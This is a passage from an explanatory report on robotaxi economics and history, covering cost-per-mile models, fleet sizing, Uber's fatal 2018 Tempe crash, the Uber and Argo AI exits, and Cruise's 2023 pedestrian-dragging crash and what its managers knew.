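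Becker and colleagues assumed that the cost of remote workers would cancel out the savings from no longer managing drivers, so they kept overheads almost the same with and without a driver. They said they had no better data. With one $40-an-hour worker for every ten cars, remote staff would add nearly 16 cents per passenger-kilometre in San Francisco, more than three times the whole allowance for overheads. With one worker for every 40 cars, they would add 4 cents.

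The hardware prices are also optimistic. The team assumed mass-production prices, including only $5,000 for sensors and computers, which put the cost of a whole San Francisco robotaxi below $25,000. At the IEA's figure of $70,000 for a recent Waymo vehicle, depreciation would rise from 2.6 cents per passenger-kilometre to more than 8. With that increase and the more expensive remote staff, the total would be roughly 43 cents. A driverless taxi would still cost less than half as much as one with a driver, which supports this part of the optimistic case.

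How much a company saves depends on local wages. Becker and colleagues found that automation and electric power together cut taxi costs by 85% in Zurich but by only 34% in Delhi. The saving was $2.35 per passenger-kilometre in Zurich and 23 cents in Beijing. Chinese operators such as Pony.ai therefore save less for each driver they replace, which gives them more reason to buy cheap vehicles.

The comparison with private cars is much closer. In the Zurich estimates, the cost of a taxi fell from $2.76 to 41 cents per passenger-kilometre when it became driverless, while a private car cost 45 cents, or 42 cents if it were electric and drove itself. Bösch and colleagues expected many people to keep their cars because an extra trip costs so little once they own one. Fuel, tyres and maintenance for an ordinary car come to about 17 cents per kilometre, while a driverless taxi carrying its usual 1.4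 passengers costs about 58 cents per vehicle-kilometre. Car owners will compare those two numbers, so the taxi company has to persuade them to give up their cars.

### A higher estimate for San Francisco

Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that it would be hard for driverless taxis even to match the price of private cars. In an early version of their study, they estimated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile, compared with 72 cents for a private car, according to The Irish Times' *Your robo-taxi's outside*.

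In the published version, *Autonomous taxis & public health* (2020), Nunes and Hernandez calculated that closing the gap would require utilization to rise from 52% to 100% and profit to fall from 27 cents to 17 cents a mile. No fleet can reach 100% utilization, because cars must charge and drive empty between rides.

Nunes and Hernandez found that sharing rides could bring fares down to the cost of private cars if the average number of people aboard rose from 1.67 to 2.2. But passengers may want a discount for travelling with strangers, and the average would then have to reach 2.92.

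A study of health and costs, *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, ranked the alternatives in the same order. It put total costs at $286,146 for ordinary human-driven vehicles, $447,667 for autonomous taxis and $570,032 for human-driven taxis, so the claim in its title is true only in comparison with human-driven taxis.

The two San Francisco estimates differ widely. The table shows the figures from Becker and colleagues converted to dollars per mile for a car with its usual number of passengers.

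| San Francisco | Becker and colleagues | Nunes and Hernandez |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, per mile | $0.53 | $1.58 to $6.01 |
| Private car, per mile | $1.59 | $0.72 |
| Utilization | 46% | 52% |
| Remote staff | No net cost | An added cost |

Both teams assumed that taxis carry passengers about half of the time, so utilization can't explain the gap. Part of it comes from the private cars they used for comparison. Becker and colleagues included $4,200 a year for parking at city-centre prices, which adds 58 cents a mile for a car driven about 7,200 miles a year. Nunes and Hernandez compared the robotaxi with an older car, according to Business Insider. A robotaxi could be cheaper than a private car for someone who rents a parking space downtown, but more expensive for someone with an old car and a driveway.

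In estimating the robotaxi's cost, Nunes and Hernandez included profit and remote oversight, while the other team used future hardware prices and left out profit. The illustrative $2.31 a mile falls within Nunes and Hernandez's higher range. Their assumptions were closer to reality for a company starting a service around 2020, because sensors were not yet cheap and a remote worker could not yet oversee many cars. For a mature fleet, their upper figure of $6.01 looks too high, since the illustrative example reaches it only with nearly one remote worker per car.

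A robotaxi can cost somewhat more per mile than a private car and still compete, because passengers get back the time they would have spent driving. Nunes and Hernandez concluded that the value of that time was essential to widespread adoption. At 15 miles per hour, time valued at $10 an hour is worth 67 cents a mile. That would cover much of the cost gap at the lower end of their range, though a taxi with a driver offers the same benefit.

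The low fares that were supposed to create an enormous market would also have left thin margins to cover research, so a company would have needed a very large fleet before it made any money. A car that drives 60,000 miles a year, 40% of them empty, has 36,000 paid miles. At a margin of 27 cents per paid mile, it earns $9,720 a year, so a company with fixed costs of $1 billion would need about 103,000 cars to break even. At 17 cents, it would need about 163,000.

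### The evening rush

Demand for taxis changes through the day, but a company that owns its cars pays for them even when demand is low. On a platform such as Uber, drivers bring their own cars and decide whether to wait, move to a busier area or log off. A robotaxi fleet manager has to make those decisions for every vehicle, as *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) explains, and also find time and space to charge it.

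Suppose a city needs the following number of cars, with the other inputs as in the worked example.

| Time of day | Hours | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|
| Morning and evening rush | 4 | 1,000 |
| Rest of the day | 12 | 500 |
| Night | 8 | 100 |

A fleet of 1,000 cars can serve everyone. Each car drives an average of 10.8 hours a day and about 59,000 miles a year, at a cost of $2.33 per paid mile. Half the fleet is idle at noon.

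A fleet of 500 would leave half of the rush-hour passengers without a ride, but each car would drive 17.6 hours a day and about 96,000 miles a year, and the cost would fall to $1.73 per paid mile. The second 500 cars, working only in the four busiest hours, would each cover about 22,000 miles a year and cost $4.96 per paid mile, well above GM's figure of $3 for ride-hailing with a driver. The real difference would be somewhat smaller, because a car that works four hours a day lasts longer and needs less cleaning.

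Researchers in Zurich found a similar trade-off when they simulated fleets of different sizes. "If the fleet is too small, the service is not attractive to users," Kay Axhausen, who co-wrote the 2018 cost model, told EE World in *Driverless vehicles may lead to traffic congestion in cities*. If the fleet is too large, the service becomes too expensive. The best size was about 3,000 taxis, at 0.56 francs per kilometre, close to the cost of a private car.

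Operators can reduce the problem by charging and cleaning cars at midday, raising fares during the rush or letting passengers wait longer. Reck and Axhausen (2018), in *Should markets of autonomous taxis be regulated?*, suggested that governments might need to subsidise shared rides at peak hours, mainly to limit congestion. Sharing would also reduce the number of cars needed.

Human-driven taxis seem unlikely to disappear while demand has such sharp peaks, although Reck and Axhausen expected them to because they could not compete on cost. A robotaxi can be cheaper than a human driver over a full day but more expensive for the few hours when the city needs every car. The cheapest arrangement may be a robotaxi fleet sized for ordinary hours, with human drivers added at peak times.

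### What later models changed

In cost models from 2026, the driver accounts for a smaller share of the cost of a taxi ride. The transport study *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026) estimates that a contracted taxi costs $1.39 a mile for the driver and 82 cents for the car, then rounds the total up to $3 to cover the operator's margin and regulatory costs. Removing the driver would cut that to $1.61, a saving of 46%, before any spending on sensors or remote staff. Keeney had forecast a price 90% below that of a taxi.

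*Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (2026) uses an operating cost of $18 per vehicle-hour for a simulated fleet of 850 cars in New York. At 15 miles per hour and with 40% empty miles, that is $2 per paid mile. The $18 is a model input rather than a measurement from a real fleet, but the resulting cost per mile is much closer to the illustrative $2.31 than to 35 cents.

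*The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) calculates the cost per passenger of driverless shuttles in two areas of Atlanta by multiplying an hourly cost by the number of shuttles and hours, then dividing by the number of passengers. Larger fleets improved service and attracted more passengers, but the cost per passenger rose because ridership grew more slowly than spending. Although the hourly costs were hypothetical, the result supports the point that a bigger fleet is cheaper per ride only if the new vehicles stay busy, contrary to the common belief that it always is.

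The early models also included little about where cars charge. Many fleets depend on one or a few central depots, according to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, so a manager who sends a car towards likely passengers must consider its battery and its distance from the depot. A car that runs low far from the depot drives extra miles without passengers, and a car that charges during rush hour earns no fares in that time.

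Consultancies now say operators may reach low costs gradually. In *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, McKinsey expects early robotaxis to cost about as much as ride-hailing, and the cost per mile to fall by more than half between 2025 and 2030. P3 Group's *Producing the Autonomous Vehicle Kilometer* puts the cost of early commercial services at about €2.50 per vehicle-kilometre and that of mature ones at about €1.40, roughly the same as a conventional taxi. Both firms sell advice to the industry, and their forecasts depend on fleets much larger than today's.

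In January 2026 an average ride in San Francisco cost $19.69 with Waymo and $17.47 with Uber, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Tesla charged much less, at $1.99 per kilometre or about $3.20 a mile, and was probably subsidising its rides. Even Tesla's fare was about nine times what Keeney had forecast for 2020. Fares are a poor guide to costs, however, because a company with more customers than its cars can serve has little reason to lower its price.

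## 2018 to 2022: Uber's fatal test crash and the parent companies that stopped paying

The savings in the cost models begin only when a company can take the safety monitor out of the car. Uber had already cut its monitors from two per test car to one when, on the night of March 18, 2018, one of its cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber gave up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, less than three years later. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, the self-driving developer they owned together, in October 2022.

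### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, approached at about 44 miles per hour. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

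| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
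| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore registered a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, many of which seemed to be standing still. Uber's engineers also had not programmed the car to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

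About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined mainly as one requiring braking harder than 0.71 g, about three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the monitor could take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. During that second, the car travelled about 60 feet and gave the monitor no warning.

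After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and the software planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found in a track test that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict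 by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo to run both systems together.

The safety monitor was watching a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive monitor would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it.

### What the NTSB found about Uber

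The NTSB named the monitor's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its monitors and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing.

People predictably become complacent when they watch a machine that rarely fails. The monitor in Uber's crash had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. As a car improves, its monitor has less to do and becomes less likely to notice the next failure, so a company can't assume that a monitor will provide the same protection throughout testing.

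Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the monitors at work, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 monitors breaking the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the monitor in the Tempe crash.

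Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee in each car logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet made logging simple enough for one person, and that having one employee per car allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change also gave the remaining monitor more to do and removed a safeguard.

The wages Uber saved were small compared with its budget. It employed 254 monitors in Tempe, so pairing each with a second person would have meant hiring 254 more. Assuming 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, their wages would have been about $15 million, or 3% of the $457 million Uber reported spending on self-driving and other technology projects in 2018. But recruits needed at least three weeks of training, while splitting up existing pairs meant Uber could put far more cars on the road almost immediately.

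### What employees told reporters

Reporters heard about commercial pressure within days of the crash. In *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, Wakabayshi (2018) reported from internal documents that Uber was having trouble reaching its target of 13 miles between interventions by a monitor. Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California. The figures are only loosely comparable because the companies tested on different roads, but that difference alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

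Uber nevertheless planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to Morris (2018) in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*. Some employees had objected to switching to one monitor. Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that a manager had also emailed colleagues a warning just days before the crash.

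Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit. Boing Boing (2018) quoted a New York Times report that the Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride in which nobody had to intervene.

Business Insider published the most detailed account of these preparations in November 2018, after interviewing seven current and former employees. Staff called the planned trip "Dara's ride". Managers in the unit, where directors earned around $1 million a year, feared for their jobs. In November 2017 a product manager asked engineers to allow only one "bad experience" per ride in a public demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

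In their email, they gave safety as the reason, since a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers and an attentive monitor should already have taken over. One employee pointed out that gentler reactions would also make the ride smoother. Several others said that bonuses rewarded people for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them. But the company acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", because staff who wanted a car to drive many miles unaided might hesitate to take control. After the investigation appeared, Khosrowshahi told employees that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

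### Whether commercial pressure contributed

The NTSB did not mention budgets, launch dates or competition in its statement of probable cause or its 19 findings. It came closest to linking the crash to money when it recorded Uber's explanation that using one monitor per car allowed more testing. The agency did not examine whether managers had cut corners to meet a deadline, so its report doesn't rule that out.

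Uber's decision to remove the second safety monitor is the best evidence of commercial pressure. The company said it wanted to run more cars, employees told reporters the same, and the NTSB found that the decision increased risk. Nobody can know whether a second person would have seen Herzberg, but it seems very unlikely that the monitor would have streamed a television show for 39 minutes beside a colleague.

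The evidence that the request for smoother rides led to the braking restriction is weaker. The engineers in their email and Uber in its explanation to the NTSB both attributed the restriction to false alarms or their dangers, and immature software does produce false alarms. The request came only two days earlier, which suggests a link, but Business Insider found no document in which anyone connected the two.

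Fear of closure may also have eased by March. Senior executives left a meeting days before the crash convinced that Uber should continue with self-driving cars, according to a New York Times article republished by ABC15. But the staff preparing for the ride may not have known this, and the decisions about monitors and braking dated from the previous autumn.

### What the unit cost Uber

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later with two people monitoring each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. It kept paying the unit's engineers during the suspension.

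Uber disclosed in its April 2019 share-listing prospectus that it had spent $230 million on the research in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, or $1.07 billion in total (Carrier Management, 2019). At the 2018 rate, Uber would have spent about $340 million during the nine-month pause. The figures slightly overstate the cost of the cars because they include flying vehicles and other projects (Axios, *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks*, 2019). Business Insider's sources had estimated spending of $600 million to $1 billion a year, which suggests that employees could be wrong about the unit's finances even if they described their own work accurately.

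Self-driving and the other projects took up 30% of Uber's research budget in 2018. Uber was asking new shareholders to fund self-driving but no longer expected it to transform the business soon. According to MediaPost, Uber predicted in its prospectus a "long period of hybrid autonomy", in which human drivers would continue to serve most customers.

Outside investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, for a stake of about 14%. Toyota and the parts maker DENSO together invested $667 million, and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion, including the new money. The investment was enough to cover a little over two years of the unit's spending at the 2018 rate.

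### The transfer to Aurora

The pandemic began before that money ran out. In the second quarter of 2020, bookings for Uber's rides fell by about three-quarters from a year earlier, while bookings for food delivery more than doubled. In the third quarter, Uber had an adjusted loss of $625 million, including $104 million from the self-driving unit and other technology projects. Khosrowshahi had promised investors an adjusted profit before the end of 2021, and closing or selling the unit would remove up to a sixth of the loss without affecting customers.

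The cars' progress gave him little reason to wait. A manager in the unit wrote to him in 2020 that the car struggled with simple routes and that somebody had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us", according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot.

In December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, which the Associated Press (2020) described as part of a slimming down of the company. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). Together, Uber and the unit's employees and outside investors received 40% of Aurora.

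On paper, the deal was better for Uber than its $400 million payment to Aurora suggests. At Aurora's reported $10 billion valuation, Uber's stake was worth $2.6 billion, or $2.2 billion after subtracting the payment. The unit had cost Uber about $2.5 billion over five years. The whole 40% of Aurora was worth $4 billion, the same value Reuters put on the unit, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). That was 45% below the unit's 2019 valuation.

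But Uber had exchanged its self-driving unit for shares in Aurora, another company with almost no revenue. Aurora, which later concentrated on trucks, listed its stock at $10 a share in November 2021. Within a year the price had fallen by about four-fifths.

### Argo AI runs out of investors

Argo AI, founded in Pittsburgh in 2016, was supposed to supply the software for Ford's promised driverless car. Ford committed $1 billion to it in 2017, to be spent over five years. In 2019 Volkswagen agreed to contribute $1 billion in cash and its self-driving subsidiary, which the partners valued at $1.6 billion. It also agreed to buy $500 million of Argo shares from Ford. The deal valued Argo at more than $7 billion, about the same as Uber's self-driving unit.

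When Argo closed, it was further along than Uber's unit had been. In May 2022 it began running cars without safety monitors in Miami and Austin, initially for its own employees. It still needed several years of funding to build a large business, and its owners wanted others to share the cost.

In October 2022 Ford told investors that Argo had failed to attract new investors and that it would stop funding the company. Argo, which had about 2,000 employees, closed, and Ford and Volkswagen offered jobs to some of them. Ford wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion and reported a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. Volkswagen wrote off about €1.9 billion.

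A write-down lowers the value of an asset in a company's accounts, but the company pays out no cash when it records one. Ford's write-down was far larger than the $1 billion it had originally committed because Ford had raised the value of its stake in 2020, when Volkswagen completed its investment, and booked a $3.5 billion gain. Much of the 2022 loss therefore reversed that paper gain.

### Driver assistance as a use of capital

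Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off, and that Ford might not have to develop the technology itself. He estimated that the industry had invested about $100 billion without anyone showing how to make a profit at scale. Ford would spend its money on Level 2 and Level 3 systems, which it could sell in its own cars much sooner.

Ford already sold a Level 2 system called BlueCruise, which steers on mapped motorways while the driver watches the road. At launch, the software cost $600 for three years. Ford sells roughly 4 million vehicles a year, so if a tenth of buyers paid that price, each year's sales would bring in $240 million. A robotaxi company with a contribution margin of $20,000 per car would need 12,000 cars to earn as much, 50% more than existed worldwide in 2025. The comparison somewhat favours driver assistance,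 because the $240 million is revenue and Ford must still pay for hardware and support.

Driver assistance also needs less capital, because customers pay for the cars and supervise the software. Ford can sell a system that handles only motorways, but a robotaxi company can't charge for driverless rides until its cars can handle the whole trip.

The argument against Ford's choice is that driver assistance has less profit potential than driverless software. A taxi with driver assistance still needs a paid driver, and car makers soon can't charge much for a feature they all offer. A car maker that stops developing driverless software may later have to buy it from a supplier with few competitors. Ford accepted that risk in return for earlier income and a smaller loss if driverless cars took another decade. General Motors made a similar choice when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

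### Why the parents lost patience

| | Uber, December 2020 | Ford, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Business that promised earlier income | Food delivery and its existing ride service | Driver assistance in its own cars |
| US central bank's interest rate | Close to zero | 3% to 3.25% |
| Share prices of technology companies | Near record highs | Nasdaq index down about 30% since January |
| What happened to the unit | Aurora took it over | It closed |

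Uber left self-driving development even though its share price had more than tripled since March 2020 and it could probably have raised money for several more years of research. The self-driving unit made it harder for Uber to keep its promise of a profit in 2021. In the same month it left, Uber completed its purchase of the delivery company Postmates, which brought customers and revenue immediately. It paid $2.65 billion in shares, slightly more than the self-driving unit had cost in five years.

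High share prices helped Uber sell its self-driving unit. Aurora could pay with its highly valued stock, and its investors were willing to fund a larger group of engineers. Argo's owners had no such buyer in 2022. Investors interested in self-driving software could buy Aurora's shares for about a fifth of their listing price, so Argo would have had to accept a very low valuation to attract them.

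Higher interest rates also made distant profits worth less. Suppose a parent company expects a $1 billion profit from driver assistance in two years, or the same profit from robotaxis in ten. The table shows what each profit is worth today if investors require a yearly return of 10% or 13%.

| Present value of $1 billion | At 10% | At 13% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in two years | $826 million | $783 million | 5% |
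| Paid in ten years | $386 million | $295 million | 24% |

Raising the discount rate by three percentage points, as much as the central bank's rate had risen by October 2022, cuts the present value of a profit expected far in the future by almost a quarter and hardly changes the value of one expected soon. Ford still had more than $30 billion in cash, so it could have paid for Argo by itself. But it also planned to spend $50 billion on electric vehicles by 2026, and Argo had to compete with that plan and with driver assistance for funding.

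Interest rates probably brought Ford's decision forward, but they don't fully explain it. Even at 10%, the robotaxi profit in the example is worth less than half as much as the earlier profit. Ford had expected Argo's technology to reach the market in 2021, and each year of delay pushed the profit back another year while the spending continued. Alphabet faced the same interest rates but kept funding Waymo. Alphabet was much more profitable than Ford, and Waymo was already selling driverless rides.

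Neither Uber nor Volkswagen left the business for good. According to Axios, by May 2026 Uber had potential investments of up to $10 billion in self-driving vehicles, about four times what it had spent on its own self-driving unit. It was also preparing to offer Volkswagen's robotaxis in Los Angeles.

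## 2021 to 2024: Cruise's expansion, crash and closure

General Motors kept funding its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, for two years after Ford stopped funding Argo AI. Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013, and GM bought it in 2016. By the summer of 2023 Cruise was selling driverless rides and preparing to open in more cities. In October one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise's staff failed to mention the dragging when they briefed state and federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company never resumed its driverless service.

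### The targets and the accounts

In 2021 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that Cruise could bring in up to $50 billion a year by 2030, according to William Riggs' *On GM & Cruise*. That was about two-fifths of GM's 2020 revenue, which CarExpert put at $122 billion. The target for 2025 was $1 billion, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*.

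Dan Ammann, who had moved from GM's presidency to run Cruise, showed investors a graph of an "exponential Cruise fleet ramp". It ended at a million or more vehicles by 2030, according to RTTNews' *General Motors' Cruise To Launch 1 Mln Self-driving Cars By 2030* (2021). To earn $50 billion, a million cars would each have to take in $50,000, a modest sum for a busy taxi. The planned fleet size was more ambitious, at about 125 times the number of robotaxis in the world in 2025.

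Riggs, who studies self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, thought the revenue forecast had some basis. It was probably based on Cruise expanding at full speed and introducing the Origin, a driverless van that could carry more passengers than a car. GM later paused production of the van.

General Motors' *2023 Annual Report* gives Cruise's results for the next three years. The adjusted loss is the loss before interest and tax, excluding charges that GM considered exceptional.

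| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | 106 | 102 | 102 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,196 | 1,890 | 2,695 |

Passengers paid Cruise less than even its small reported revenue. GM reclassified most of this revenue as interest and other non-operating income in its group accounts. Cruise also reported slightly more revenue in 2021, before it charged anyone for a driverless ride, than in 2023. Its reported revenue rose to $257 million in 2024, when it had no driverless service, but almost none of that remained after GM combined Cruise's accounts with its own.

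Cruise would have needed about 11,000 cars to reach $1 billion in revenue in 2025 if each had earned $90,000 a year in fares, as Larkfield's cars do. It had about 400 cars in the autumn of 2023.

GM also bore a growing share of the cost. In 2022 it bought the stake held by SoftBank, which had agreed in 2018 to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. It then spent about $900 million over two years buying Cruise shares from employees, who could not sell them on a stock exchange.

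### The expansion of 2023

Cruise began giving driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. It received permits for Phoenix in September 2022, started work on a service in Austin, and explored Nashville, Dubai and Japan. GM told investors that Cruise aimed to offer its services "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric".

Cruise's costs gave it good reason to open in many cities quickly. It was losing $2.7 billion a year, mostly from developing software that every city could share. Launching in ten cities would have cost at most $300 million, by BCG's estimate.

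The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether Cruise's cars could operate in San Francisco without a human driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether Cruise could charge for rides. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise to sell rides throughout the city at all hours. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), city officials had objected that robotaxis obstructed fire engines and held up traffic, and the hearings were unusually contentious.

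A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the Cruise car's passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to scale back, and the company halved its fleet, Fortune (2023) reported. Cruise now had permission to sell more rides but fewer cars to provide them, and it needed the DMV's goodwill to grow again.

### What 1.5 workers per car meant

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Two people familiar with the operation told the newspaper that workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. *Robotaxi Economics* (DSHR's Blog, 2023) called these economics the "really devastating" part of the story.

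Kyle Vogt, who had succeeded Ammann as chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that reducing this further would save little money, Gizmodo (2023) reported. He added that the mileage figure counted every session a car started, including many that the car resolved before anyone looked. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduced his explanation.

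These numbers measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | What it implies, with illustrative wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 workers per car | All operations staff on the payroll, on every shift | $90,000 per car per year at $30 an hour |
| A session every 4 to 5 miles | How often a car asks for help | A request every 16 to 20 minutes at 15 miles per hour |
| 2% to 4% of the time | How much of a car's driving time involves help | 5 to 11 cents a mile at $40 an hour, if assistants are never idle |

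The last two rows imply that an average session lasted about 20 to 50 seconds. Frequent requests can therefore be cheap, and Vogt was right that Cruise could save little by reducing them. Even if assistants spent half their time waiting, they would have cost Cruise only 11 to 21 cents a mile.

Despite Vogt's argument, the 1.5 workers per car would still have been a large expense. At $30 an hour, their wages would have used up all the fares a Larkfield car earns. They would have worked about 3,000 hours per car each year, while a taxi on the road for ten hours a day needs 3,650 hours of driving, so Cruise would have saved less than a fifth of the labour. If its cars had worked 20 hours a day with the same staff, the saving would have been almost three-fifths, which helps explain why all-day service mattered so much to the company.

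The ratio would probably have fallen as the fleet grew, because a depot with 500 cars does not need ten times as many managers and guards as one with 50. Cruise may also have hired people for an expansion that had not yet happened. The figure therefore describes Cruise's costs in 2023 fairly well but is a poor basis for estimating what a large fleet would cost.

### The crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody aboard waited at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green, and both cars accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against the signal. Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the next seconds from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

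| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane while the car accelerates through 13.5 miles per hour |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles per hour |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
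| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

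The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could meet, but it did not account for a collision between them. It lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. Uber's software had a similar weakness in 2018. According to Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, Cruise's car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

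The car dragged the woman because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after side impacts. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet if her body had not made the wheel slip. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have checked before driving on.

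Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already moving. One described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman concluded that the staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, though Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not establish exactly what the staff saw. Whatever they saw, the car had restarted after a twentieth of a second, too soon for anyone to stop it.

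Koopman argued in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by keeping a safety monitor in the car, or by making the car wait for a remote worker's approval before moving after it hit a pedestrian. Paying a monitor in every car would have eliminated the savings from not employing drivers. Waiting for approval would have cost Cruise almost no money because such collisions are rare, but the car would have stood in traffic longer. Pulling over may have looked like the responsible choice because the city was already complaining about stopped robotaxis.

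### What the managers knew

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told the authorities, and Cruise filed the firm's report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they did not interview any regulators.

At 3:45 the morning after the crash, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an online channel that then had 77 members that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including senior managers, attended meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 where the dragging was discussed. They gained access to a 45-second video of the dragging at 6:28.

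The managers were more worried about the news coverage, because early reports blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. "We are under siege," wrote Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs. Cruise also had a commercial reason to worry, because the DMV's director was due at its offices that morning to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet.

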